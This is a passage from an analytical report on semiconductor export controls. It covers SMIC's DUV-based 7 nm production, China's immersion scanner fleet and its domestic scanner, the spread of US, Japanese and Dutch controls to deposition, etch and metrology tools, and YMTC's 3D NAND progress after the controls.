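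Multi-patterning can be cheaper than EUV. *Circuit-Guided Exploration* rates the cost of immersion SAQP as medium and that of EUV as high. Its pitch limits apply to simple parallel lines, however, and SAQP compares less favourably with EUV as a layer needs more cuts.

### SMIC's 7 nm process and its successors

Chipmakers never needed EUV to make 7 nm chips, though some people believed they did. TSMC made its first ones with immersion scanners, and according to Lithos Graphien, a handful of critical layers took three or four passes each. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, points out that SMIC produced and sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without EUV.

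Export rules had allowed Chinese fabs to keep buying an ASML immersion scanner called the 1980Di. Its specified alignment was too loose for 7 nm production, but Lithos Graphien explains how a fab could improve it. Fabs normally let a wafer pass through any of several matched scanners, which keeps production flexible but nearly doubles the alignment error. A fab can instead send each wafer back to the same scanner for all its critical layers. It can also run the scanner more slowly, take more measurements, and strip and reprint any misaligned layer. These steps reduce each scanner's output. If 30% of exposures need reprinting, for example, the fab needs about 30% more scanners. Lithos Graphien was describing what was possible, without direct knowledge of what SMIC did.

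According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC now makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor with a more advanced process, N+3, which also relies on ASML's immersion scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres write that SMIC is developing a 5 nm process, which may be N+3 under another name. They cite estimates that it costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%.

These are outside estimates, and "as low as" implies that some yields are higher, but they still suggest that SMIC's costs are much higher. If the extra 40–50% refers to the cost of processing a wafer, and yields are 20% at SMIC and 80% at TSMC, a working chip would cost SMIC almost six times as much as it costs TSMC (1.45 × 80 ÷ 20 = 5.8). A consumer phone company could not absorb that for long without help, but a state that wants its own AI processors might accept it.

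### How much can China's DUV scanners produce?

China has about 350 immersion scanners. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, gives the number of DUV machines it relies on for advanced chipmaking as 343. The AEI report estimates what a part of this fleet could do, in four steps:

- ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of its DUV sales, so they probably received about 90 of these.
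- A scanner that handles 275 wafers an hour, every hour of the year, can make 2.4 million passes over a wafer.
- A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical ones take two to four exposures each on an immersion scanner.
- A Chinese fab therefore uses 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the 90 scanners could support several million 7 nm wafers and that the whole fleet will almost certainly be able to print the 1.6 million logic dies (individual chips) Huawei wants in 2026.

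The first conclusion looks too high. Ninety scanners could make at most 216 million passes a year. Each wafer needs 92 to 116 passes, with two to four for each of the 12 critical layers and one for each of the 68 ordinary layers, so the scanners could process about 1.9 to 2.3 million wafers. The total could be higher if the fab printed the easier layers on simpler scanners. But no scanner runs at full speed all year, the techniques that improve alignment slow it down further, and many of the 90 went to fabs that make memory or older kinds of chips.

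The second conclusion is much better supported. If 80 large AI dies fit on a wafer and only 20% of them work, Huawei's 1.6 million dies would take 100,000 wafers and at most 11.6 million passes. Five scanners could theoretically handle that many. At a third of their theoretical rate, 15 would be enough.

Something other than the number of scanners therefore probably limits Chinese production, which Fedasiuk and Torres put at only 1–2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry. They name memory and packaging as the other bottlenecks for AI chips. Within the logic fabs, the limit could be yield, or the supply of etch, deposition and metrology tools for the additional steps, which a calculation based on scanners leaves out. The result also depends on the scanners continuing to work, which they may not without ASML's maintenance.

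### The Chinese immersion scanner

China could eventually replace the ASML machines in this fleet with its own. On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. The next day Potkin's Reuters article, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. It has taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. It planned to build about five scanners in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

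Five machines is a small number to call "mass production", since ASML delivers about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year. Tom's Hardware reports that the first Chinese units will go through trials on production lines instead of making chips in volume. The scanner reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning, but Aishengna has not published its speed or alignment accuracy. ASML's best immersion scanner processes 330 wafers an hour with an alignment error of 2.5 nm. The Financial Times compared an earlier prototype from Yuliangsheng to a machine that ASML introduced in 2008.

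Potkin's source also said the scanner needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts warned that building a few scanners is very different from building ones that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. Three months later, Chiu still thought the Chinese machines were not ready for production.

It is also unclear how much of the scanner is made in China. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Financial Times found that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the builders depend on lenses from second-hand machines or intermediaries, they could assemble a handful of scanners but would have trouble making 20 a year.

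Some in the industry doubt that better technology would be enough. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) is apparently by the same engineer who wrote about the 1980Di in 2023. He rejects estimates that China will match the restricted immersion scanners by 2030, arguing that Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's and that even Nikon cannot get them into advanced fabs. He thinks Washington should keep allowing some sales of immersion scanners to China, and opposes a proposed American ban, because the sales leave a domestic rival without customers.

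Nikon's experience may be a poor guide to Aishengna's prospects, though. Nikon has to sell to fabs that are free to choose ASML, whereas since the end of 2025 the Chinese government has required chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of the equipment for it from domestic suppliers. A Chinese fab that is subject to this rule and unsure whether it can buy from ASML next year has good reason to accept a worse machine while its makers improve it.

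## Why controls were extended from lithography to other tools

The United States cut a Chinese chipmaker off from American deposition, etch and inspection tools in October 2018, eight months before ASML's licence for the EUV scanner expired. The familiar account of these controls wrongly starts with the Netherlands withholding that scanner in 2019. It is largely right about what followed, when Chinese fabs worked around the ban with older scanners and extra etching, and governments then restricted the etchers as well.

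### The first cut-offs, in 2018 and 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) required a licence to supply anything under US jurisdiction to Fujian Jinhua, a chipmaker about to start making DRAM, with a presumption of denial. The notice did not list any types of tool. American companies do not make lithography scanners for volume production, so Jinhua mainly lost tools for other steps, as well as the American engineers who maintained them.

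The official reason was partly to protect the business of American DRAM makers. The Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) argued that Jinhua's new factory, probably using American technology, "threatens the long term economic viability of U.S. suppliers" of memory chips for military systems. Later rules aimed instead to slow China's military and AI development.

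EUV lithography scanners were already on a control list in 2018, since ASML needed a licence to export one, and they were the first of these tools that no buyer in China could get. But the first Chinese fab to lose its suppliers lost access mainly to tools other than lithography, for reasons unrelated to EUV.

Some etch and deposition tools had been controlled before. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the United States lifted a control on certain plasma etchers in 2015 because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement could supply them. It had also removed an older control on deposition tools because of technological change and foreign supply. China is outside Wassenaar, and AMEC was already making etchers there.

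In December 2020 BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, on much milder terms than it had set for Jinhua. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that the presumption of denial covered only equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm or below. BIS judged everything else case by case. EUV scanners meet that description, but most etchers and deposition tools don't, because fabs use them for several generations of chips.

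The committee obtained licensing records from two toolmakers for roughly the four years after the listing. The toolmakers had applied 262 times to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 149 of the applications, denied 27, and had either returned the rest without action or not yet decided them. The committee thinks the approved tools were very unlikely to be advanced ones. That is only partly reassuring, because multi-patterning also uses tools that are not specific to advanced chips, and SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022.

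### The rules of 2022 to 2025

From October 2022, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted whole types of tool. The table lists the tools other than scanners that each set of rules added.

| In force | Rules | Buyers affected | Deposition | Etch | Metrology and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | US list | All in China | 11 entries, all for metal layers | None | None |
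| July 2023 | Japanese list | All outside 42 favoured countries and regions | 11 entries | 3 entries | 1 entry, for EUV masks |
| Sept 2023 | Dutch list | All outside the EU | ALD of certain metals, epitaxy, one kind of insulating film | None | None |
| Nov 2023 | US revision | All in China and other arms-embargoed countries | 16 entries, plus epitaxy | Precise dry etch, selective wet etch | EUV mask inspection |
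| Dec 2024 | US additions to the country-wide list | As above | More metals and insulators, including for DRAM | Etch for stacked memory | None |
| Dec 2024 | New US codes 3B993 and 3B994 | Mainly named buyers and advanced fabs | Hard masks, DRAM insulators | DRAM capacitor etch; high-aspect-ratio etch moved here | Defect inspection, overlay, 3D measurement |
| Apr 2025 | Dutch addition | All outside the EU | None | None | Certain measuring and inspection tools |

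All eleven entries on the US list of October 2022 were for machines that deposit the metal in a chip's contacts, wiring and transistor gates. None were for scanners or etchers. As chips shrink, their lowest wires become so narrow that electrical resistance limits performance. BIS wrote the following year that "these metal layers now create a bottleneck to transistor performance."

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out to "limit the PRC's ability to obtain semiconductor manufacturing capabilities" for military uses and human rights abuses. The uses it mentioned included nuclear weapons design, missiles, military decision-making and AI surveillance. BIS also argued that China deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military industry, so an exporter often cannot tell what a fab's chips are for. BIS therefore regulated support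 for advanced chipmaking in general, without requiring proof of a military customer.

The same rule's end-use control covered etchers and metrology tools bound for advanced fabs. Fabs in China owned by American or allied companies, such as South Korean memory makers, were eligible for case-by-case review. BIS expected about 50 extra licence applications a year for the listed tools, compared with 1,600 for advanced chips and computers.

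The rule also required American companies to get a licence before sending Chinese toolmakers items for developing or producing chipmaking tools. Companies complained that this would cover basic materials, and in 2023 BIS narrowed the requirement to items on the US control list. It kept the requirement for those items because Chinese-made tools would eventually make its controls on fabs pointless.

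CSIS had described the eleven types of tool as having no foreign substitute, but companies commenting on the rule told BIS that at least three of the entries also covered machines available outside the United States and used for older chips. BIS agreed about one entry, which covered tools for thin layers of cobalt, and removed it. It also tightened the wording of another.

After the three governments reached an agreement in January 2023, Japan's trade ministry added 23 items to its control list: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etch and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The ministry's stated aim was to prevent military use, and the minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the measures did not target any particular country. A Japanese list limited to lithography would have achieved little, since the country's companies sell no EUV scanners and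 few immersion ones.

The Dutch list also reflected what Dutch companies sell. Besides ASML's more advanced immersion scanners and some EUV accessories, it covered equipment for ALD and epitaxy, in which ASM International specialises. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave parliament three reasons for the controls: to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, to avoid strategic dependence on other countries and to preserve the Dutch technological lead.

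The United States revised its own list in October 2023, effective that November. BIS merged its 2022 entries into the control categories that other countries already used, hoping to make it easier for them to adopt the same rules. The revision also brought the first country-wide US controls on etch since 2015. Some targeted etching for gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side. To make one, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches the silicon-germanium away sideways, leaving thin sheets of silicon. The etch must remove almost none of the silicon, and the rule on wet etching tools covers those that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon.

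BIS had to explain why an etch control would work when the previous one had failed. It said that only Wassenaar members could supply such precise equipment. That may have been true in 2023, but the argument fails if China catches up, which is what ended the earlier control.

Metrology received much less attention at this stage. The revision covered inspection tools for EUV masks, which China could not use in production because it had no working EUV scanners. The control could slow a Chinese EUV programme but not a fab making 7 nm chips with DUV.

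### What changed in December 2024

The next US rule added 24 more kinds of tool, including some for making memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data to AI processors, consists of stacked DRAM dies joined by vertical connections. BIS put etchers for these connections on the country-wide list if they can cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. BIS intended the speed and uniformity limits to identify machines suitable for volume production.

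The rule also loosened controls on some tools. It moved seven entries, including high-aspect-ratio etch, from the country-wide list to a new code, 3B993, because the tools have "legitimate applications in non-advanced-node production". Sellers still need a licence to supply these tools to an advanced fab or a listed company, but they no longer need one for every buyer in China. BIS also created 3B994 for less specialised tools, such as certain ion implanters and machines that measure three-dimensional structures.

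The new codes also covered general metrology and inspection tools for patterned wafers, including inspection tools that detect defects of 21 nm or smaller and machines that help a scanner align its exposures. These tools therefore faced weaker restrictions than the deposition tools that BIS had listed in 2022, although American companies dominate both fields. BIS probably chose the weaker restrictions because fabs use metrology tools for many generations of chips, so a country-wide ban would have disrupted ordinary chipmaking.

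The same rule introduced the two parts of the FDPR that apply to foreign-made chipmaking tools. BIS explained that Chinese companies of concern "have continued purchasing SME items produced outside the United States". The exemption for tools shipped from partner countries covers 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

According to the Select Committee, this leaves the FDPR to cover production centres such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, including factories there owned by American, Japanese and Dutch companies. The rule can therefore stop a toolmaker from avoiding the controls by shipping from Malaysia, but it does much less to restrict a Japanese company shipping from Japan, which is the greater risk for etch and many kinds of deposition.

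In April 2025 the Netherlands added certain measuring and inspection equipment to its export-control list, again on national security grounds. The main US initiative later that year was a rule on companies half owned by listed entities, which the US government soon suspended.

### Three reasons for going beyond lithography

Multi-patterning is the reason most often given for restricting tools other than lithography, and by 2024 BIS was giving it too. BIS described alignment as important because multi-patterning "enables legacy photolithography machines to create" advanced chips, and it called carbon hard masks "critical for multipatterning processes". It also restricted software for designing chips with several exposures per layer and for correcting the distortions that occur when a DUV scanner prints fine features.

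The goal of stopping multi-patterning explains the 2022 list less well. The timing fits, since SMIC's 7 nm chips had become public that summer, but the list covered machines for depositing metal contacts and wiring, which do little to replace an EUV exposure. A government trying mainly to stop multi-patterning would have started with the etchers and spacer deposition tools that divide one line into four. The end-use control did cover those tools, but only at advanced fabs.

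American market power fits the 2022 choices better. The US government had lacked the legal power to block ASML's sale of an EUV scanner, but American companies lead the world in chemical and physical vapour deposition, so it could restrict those tools before its allies had agreed to do the same. This is an inference from what BIS restricted, since BIS did not give it as a reason. The order of the controls supports it, because they covered deposition tools in 2022 and expanded to more etch tools once Japan had joined.

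The third reason is that the EUV ban initially had little effect on memory. The 2022 end-use control covered both NAND and DRAM. The 2024 rule went further by describing steps in making a DRAM cell, such as etching a capacitor hole more than 30 times as deep as it is wide and less than 40 nm across. A government trying to restrict China's supply of HBM could not have relied on lithography controls alone, because a fab also needs etch and deposition to make and stack the dies.

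The reasons for extending controls to other tools apply to different chips and tools, so they support one another. Multi-patterning and memory production gave the United States a motive to control these tools, and its market power made that possible. Where the tools are useful but the American market share is small, as in dielectric etch, the United States needs other governments to cooperate.

### Several suppliers, several laws

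Japan's controls on deposition tools came into force nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls eleven months after. The Dutch metrology controls followed the American ones by about four months. During each gap, a Chinese buyer that could no longer order from one country could still order from another.

American sellers need a licence for almost anything going to an advanced Chinese fab, while Japan and the Netherlands mainly restrict specified machines. One commenter on the 2022 rule objected that no ally had told its citizens that supporting advanced chipmaking in China might in itself support weapons programmes. Three years later the Select Committee found that Japan and the Netherlands had placed some restrictions on particular buyers, but that no ally had restricted all tools and services for those buyers.

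Even if countries adopted identical laws, each would still have an incentive to fill orders that the others refuse. If one government relents, its companies can take the whole order, and the countries that keep their controls lose revenue without denying China the tool.

### How much backfill has occurred?

The House Select Committee on the CCP collected sales data from the five leading toolmakers. It defined restricted buyers as Chinese companies on any of three US government lists, together with their known affiliates. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined revenue from companies that were restricted at the time of sale more than tripled, while the three American toolmakers' revenue from such companies fell by 56%. In 2024, ASML sold restricted buyers $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion, compared with $786 million for the three American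 companies combined.

Most of that increase was not backfill in the strict sense of replacing American sales. ASML was the larger seller, and its main business, lithography scanners, hardly competes with the American companies. Sales to restricted buyers also rose by only 50% as a share of the two companies' revenue in China. Their total Chinese revenue must therefore have roughly doubled (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2), so much of the tripling came from a general boom in Chinese demand.

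The figures also rose because more companies were restricted. The US added YMTC, China's leading NAND maker, to the Entity List in December 2022. A machine that ASML or Tokyo Electron sold to YMTC in early 2022 did not count as a restricted sale unless YMTC was already on another list, but the same machine sold in 2024 did. These additions cannot explain the whole contrast, because they also applied to the American companies, whose sales fell.

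Tokyo Electron is the better test of backfill. The American companies' restricted sales fell by $1 billion, from about $1.8 billion in 2022 ($786 million ÷ 0.44) to $0.8 billion in 2024. If Tokyo Electron's restricted sales grew at least as fast as the two foreign companies' combined total, they rose by at least $0.8 billion. The similar amounts are consistent with substantial backfill but don't prove it, because the committee did not publish which tools were sold, and Tokyo Electron may have been selling tracks, which the American companies do not make.

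Another gap in the controls appears to have been sales to Chinese companies that Washington had not yet listed. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to buyers already under restriction fell by about $900 million, while its sales to the wider group restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that some of these companies had taken over the role of the fabs that Lam could no longer supply freely, but it does not allege that any sale was illegal.

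When the committee counted sales to every company restricted by February 2025, including sales made before the restrictions, American and foreign toolmakers depended on these buyers to almost the same degree. In 2024 the buyers provided 20% of worldwide revenue for two of the American toolmakers combined, and 19% for ASML and Tokyo Electron. The American companies had obeyed tighter restrictions on listed buyers while selling heavily to buyers that were not yet listed. Washington could have reduced those sales by listing companies sooner or using more country-wide controls, but stopping Japanese and Dutch sales to listed buyers requires cooperation from Tokyo and The Hague.

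Early figures for 2025 showed a slight fall in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's restricted sales. The figures covered only the first few months of the year, so the fall could reflect the timing of deliveries.

### Stockpiling and the Chinese market

According to the Select Committee, China spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. This was 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of this spending. The committee's leaders called this stockpiling, but annual sales do not show whether machines were stored or installed in new fabs, and China was also building many fabs for older kinds of chips.

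Lithography sales provide the clearest evidence that buyers were responding to the controls. China bought 26% of the immersion scanners that ASML sold in its 2022 financial year, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. When the Dutch restricted the best models, Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero. Orders for the less advanced 1980i series, which most Chinese fabs could still buy, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China's share of ASML's revenue then dropped from 36% in 2024 to 24% in the first quarter of 2025. Early buying would explain this drop, though ASML may also have been catching up on old orders.

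Stockpiling can be legal as well as practical. BIS explained in December 2024 that if an exporter has already shipped a tool to a warehouse in China for a particular fab, moving it into that fab later does not count as a new transfer, so the new licence requirement for transfers within China does not apply. A fab with enough warehouse space could therefore stockpile tools before the next set of controls, at least those it could install and maintain without help from Americans.

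Chinese demand for etch and deposition tools has stayed high too. Lam, a leading etch company, earned about 26% of its revenue in China in the 2023 financial year and 42% in 2024, calculated from the committee's figures. In the quarter to December 2025 the share was 35%. Lam can still sell this much in China because the strictest American rules apply only to certain tools and fabs, and much of the country's chip industry remains open to it.

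Even with these leaks, the controls appear to have had some effect. The committee reports that China's capacity for advanced logic chips, most of it at SMIC, has grown little since 2020. It cites a US government estimate that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, although another analysis put the number at 800,000. American companies expected to make over 14 million. SMIC was also under the EUV ban throughout, so these figures don't show how much the etch and deposition controls contributed.

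### The industry's objection

Many of the companies that commented on the 2022 rule supported its aims but argued that unilateral US controls would be "both damaging and ineffective", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of their views. They said customers would replace American parts and tools with foreign ones to avoid US jurisdiction. American toolmakers would lose revenue that pays for research, while their rivals would gain that revenue, along with experience of working with Chinese fabs.

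The committee responds that the industry can manage without China, and it quotes toolmakers' executives. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were excluded from growth, customers would build the fabs elsewhere because the world would still need the chips. Rick Wallace of KLA made a similar point. But Wennink's argument works much less well for an American ban than for a complete allied one, because it doesn't address sales lost to foreign competitors. If every supplier refuses a Chinese fab, its production may move to a country where Lam can sell. If Tokyo Electron supplies the fab instead, the production stays in China and Lam loses the sale.

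BIS has made some allowance for the objection that controls can send orders to rival suppliers. Under the 2024 rule on foreign-made tools for certain listed companies, it will generally consider an application case by case if an equivalent foreign-made machine is available without a US licence. However, this means that a gap in one country's rules can weaken another's.

To close the gaps, the committee recommends country-wide controls on all tools that process 300 mm wafers, tighter limits on parts, and use of the FDPR if Japan and the Netherlands do not match American restrictions. Members of Congress took up some of these ideas in the MATCH Act of 2026.

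## Etch tools and the memory maker YMTC

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), founded in Wuhan in 2016 with state backing, is China's largest maker of 3D NAND. A NAND fab does not need EUV scanners, and YMTC's history is therefore a test of the etch-tool controls largely separate from the EUV ban. In late 2022 the United States cut YMTC off from American tools, including those that etch the deep holes in 3D NAND. By mid-2026 YMTC was shipping about a sixth of the world's NAND.

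### Why 3D NAND depends on deep etching

To make 3D NAND, a fab deposits a tall stack of thin films that alternate between two materials, and etches narrow holes through all of them. It then lines each hole with more films and adds silicon to carry current. A memory cell forms wherever a hole passes through a layer, so a hole through 200 layers can hold about 200 cells.

The scanner prints much the same pattern of holes on a stack of 128 layers as on one of 300, so the same generation of lithography can be used for both, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*. Etching gets harder as chipmakers add layers, because the holes get deeper without getting wider. The etcher now has to cut through 7 to 10 micrometres (µm) of film.

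Engineers measure the difficulty of etching a hole by its aspect ratio, which is the hole's depth divided by its width. A hole 8 µm deep and 0.1 µm wide has an aspect ratio of 80 to 1. A drinking straw with the same proportions would be 5 mm wide and 40 cm long.

The etch slows down as the hole deepens, because fewer reactive particles reach the bottom and the waste gases take longer to escape. Some ions enter at a slight angle and hit the walls, which makes the hole bulge partway down, a defect called bowing. Cells in the bulge behave differently from those above and below, and neighbouring holes may break into each other. Ions can also arrive at a slant, especially near the edge of the wafer, which tilts the whole hole. In a hole 8 µm deep, a tilt of half a degree moves the bottom sideways by 70 nm, most of the hole's width.

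Cryogenic etch reduces some of these problems by keeping the wafer far below freezing. Reactive molecules stick more readily to the cold surface at the bottom of the hole, so each ion removes more material. Unwanted reactions on the walls slow down, which limits bowing. The fab also needs less of the coating that normally protects the walls but can clog a narrow hole.

Lam and Tokyo Electron sell cryogenic etchers for memory production. Lam says the version it launched in 2024 etches about two and a half times as fast as conventional methods, and Tokyo Electron said in 2023 that it could etch 10 µm deep in 33 minutes. In April 2026 US lawmakers proposed banning sales of cryogenic etchers to all of China, but later dropped the proposal.

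### Building the stack in shorter decks

A fab can avoid the deepest etches by building the stack in sections called decks. It deposits the lower deck, etches the holes and plugs them with a temporary filler. Then it deposits the upper deck, etches a second set of holes directly above the first and removes the filler, which leaves continuous holes from top to bottom.

Yole Group's *YMTC 232-layer 3D NAND memory* describes a chip that YMTC launched in late 2022 and built in two decks, one with 128 layers and the other with 125. The total of 253 is higher than 232 because some layers serve as switches or spares. In a single deck, the holes would have had an aspect ratio of 109 to 1. The stack is 11.9 µm tall, which implies holes about 109 nm wide (11,900 ÷ 109) and an aspect ratio of about 55 to 1 in each deck.

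The total number of films stays the same, but the second deck needs its own hard mask, exposure, deep etch and alignment measurement, as well as steps to plug and reopen the lower holes. If the upper holes miss the lower ones, the cells below are useless. Yole Group describes the choice as a balance between the yield lost in deeper etches and the cost of repeating the etch. Suppose one very deep etch ruins 20% of the chips and an etch of half the depth ruins 5%. Two half-depth etches would then leave about 90% of the chips intact (0.95²), compared with 80% for the single etch.

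YMTC already used decks before the controls. Its 128-layer chip had two, joined by the same process that the Japanese company Kioxia used in a 112-layer chip, according to TechInsights. Decks also let a company with weaker etchers keep adding layers. Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions* predicts that YMTC will need three decks for its first chip with more than 300 layers, which would make each wafer spend longer in the fab.

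### What YMTC lost in 2022

YMTC began trying to replace American tools three years before it lost access to them. In 2019, more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked full-time on the effort, according to Nikkei Asia reporting cited in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. YMTC also formed several new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant US export controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it was responding to the risk of future ones after Washington stopped American companies from selling chips to the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE in 2018.

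YMTC was growing quickly in the meantime. At the end of 2021 its first Wuhan fab was making 100,000 wafers a month, close to full capacity, and a second was due to open by the end of 2022, according to the electronics news site Evertiq, which drew partly on Nikkei Asia. YMTC planned to start the new fab with 128-layer chips and then move to 196 or 232 layers.

All of these chips were advanced enough to fall under the October 2022 rule, so American companies needed a licence to supply or service the tools for them. That December the US government also put YMTC on the Entity List. Yole Group reports that YMTC had been about to finalise a major contract with Apple, so YMTC may have lost an important customer as well as its suppliers.

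Japanese law still allowed Tokyo Electron to supply YMTC with etchers for nine months, until Japan's own controls took effect. The company's sales to YMTC in that time are not publicly known.

Press reports in early 2023 described layoffs of up to 10% of YMTC's staff. The controls were probably only part of the reason, because the whole memory industry was in a slump. According to Yole Group, average NAND prices had fallen by 55% since the third quarter of 2021. The American memory maker Micron, which had no trouble buying tools, announced in December 2022 that it would cut about 10% of its workforce.

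The evidence of a delay is stronger. In 2025 YMTC was making nearly 130,000 wafers a month, according to a Chinese industry report cited by the research firm TrendForce. That was only 30% more than at the end of 2021, even though the second fab should have been open for more than two years. YMTC expects its third fab, due to start up in late 2026, to reach 50,000 wafers a month in 2027. If the second fab had opened on time and grown at that rate, YMTC's total would have reached 200,000 around the end of 2024. Reuters gave that figure for the first two fabs in April 2026, more than a year later.

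This estimate of the delay is rough. The 130,000 figure is actual production and the 200,000 figure is capacity, so comparing them may overstate growth between 2025 and 2026. Any memory maker might also have postponed an expansion during the slump of 2022 and 2023.

### The chips that YMTC made afterwards

Analysts have bought YMTC's products in shops and taken them apart. These teardowns show what the company can make, but not which machines it used. The table compares four of its chips. The totals in the third column include the switching and spare layers.

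| Chip | Seen by | All layers | Layers in the taller deck | Estimated aspect ratio of one deck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128-layer | c. 2021 | 141 | about 70 | 39 to 1 |
| 232-layer | late 2022 | 253 | 128 | 55 to 1 |
| 160-layer | 2024 | 180 | about 90, if it has two equal decks | 39 to 1 |
| Successor to the 160-layer chip | early 2025 | 294 | 150 | 65 to 1 |

The aspect ratios are estimates that assume the holes in every chip are 109 nm wide. For the two newest chips, they also assume that each layer is about 47 nm thick, as in the 232-layer chip. YMTC may have changed both dimensions, so the estimates are more useful for comparing the chips than as exact values.

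After the export controls, YMTC at first made chips with fewer layers. TechInsights' *YMTC's Memory Developments Highlight China's Strong Position* describes a 160-layer chip, taken from a consumer drive in 2024, that had about 70 fewer layers than its predecessor. YMTC had not disclosed the layer count, which is unusual in the industry. TechInsights thinks YMTC chose a simpler, smaller chip to cope with low yields from immature Chinese tools.

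TechInsights' case is partly circumstantial. The chip carries a mark like two mountain peaks, which the firm tentatively connects with "Wudang Shan", a rumoured YMTC project, named after a mountain, to move production to Chinese tools. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024), which cites Bloomberg, reports more defects and lower yields in YMTC's newest chips made with Chinese equipment. At that time YMTC still relied on ASML and Lam for key tools.

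YMTC made up for some of the missing layers through better design. The 160-layer chip stores 12.66 gigabits per square millimetre, 18% less than the 232-layer chip's 15.47, with 31% fewer working layers. Each layer therefore holds about 19% more data per unit of area. TechInsights attributes this to a new arrangement of the holes and to bonding two wafers together, which YMTC calls Xtacking. One wafer carries the memory cells and the other the circuits that control them, so the circuits take up no room beside the cells.

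*Chinese chipmaker ships record-breakers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that early in 2025 TechInsights found a YMTC chip with 294 layers, then the most in any commercial product. Tom's Hardware expected only 232 to store data, while TechInsights estimated about 270. By either estimate, YMTC had recovered from its step back in 2024. The chip's taller deck had 150 layers, compared with 128 before the controls, so YMTC was etching through more layers at once than when it could buy freely from Lam.

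YMTC's 294-layer chip may still depend heavily on Lam's tools, because YMTC kept the foreign machines it had already installed. 권 (2026), in *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*, reports the view that YMTC has responded to the controls by using its existing equipment to add layers, with the help of Xtacking. Xtacking, which bonds two wafers, lets YMTC choose the best process for each wafer, but it does not make the holes easier to etch. The chip is consistent both with great progress by Chinese toolmakers and with YMTC getting more out of old American etchers.

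### What AMEC's and NAURA's etchers can do

YMTC has turned to two Chinese etch companies, AMEC and NAURA. AMEC makes dielectric etchers, the type used to make memory holes. Tom's Hardware traces AMEC's work in this area to the Primo HD-RIE, a machine for deep contact holes that AMEC launched in 2015. The article says the machine was approved for "6nm flash production" at about the same time. That must be a mistake, since flat NAND never shrank below about 14 nm and 3D NAND uses much larger features.

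AMEC has told its shareholders that a later model, the Primo UD-RIE, can etch at 60 to 1 or more in volume production, and that the company is developing a machine for 90 to 1. If so, the UD-RIE could handle the decks of YMTC's first three chips in the table but might have trouble with the 150-layer deck of the fourth.

A similar estimate suggests why YMTC might choose three decks for its next generation. A 330-layer chip would be about 15.5 µm tall if YMTC did not thin the layers. Two decks would require an aspect ratio of about 71 to 1, while three would require about 47 to 1, well within the range that AMEC gives for its current machine. However, a third deck would require another round of deep etching and alignment.

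An etcher's highest aspect ratio is a poor predictor of how many good chips it produces. A fab also needs the holes to be straight and nearly identical across the wafer, and the machine to work quickly for months at a time. The lower yields reported in 2024 suggest that some Chinese tools did not meet these requirements, though neither TechInsights nor TechNode identifies the etchers as the cause.

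NAURA supplies etchers for chips with more than 300 layers, according to Tom's Hardware, but its machines may not cut the memory holes. A NAND fab also etches trenches that divide the cells into blocks, and a staircase at the edge of the stack where wires can reach each layer. Some of these steps are much easier than etching the deep holes.

Logic chips have shallower features, but they are difficult to etch because the etcher has to control widths of a few nanometres without damaging the layer below. SMIC uses NAURA's etchers on its 14 nm lines and is testing them for 7 nm. AMEC is further ahead, since TSMC uses its machines at 5 nm, though not for the finest features. Neither company has shown that it can replace American and Japanese etchers at every step of an advanced logic process.

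### YMTC in 2026

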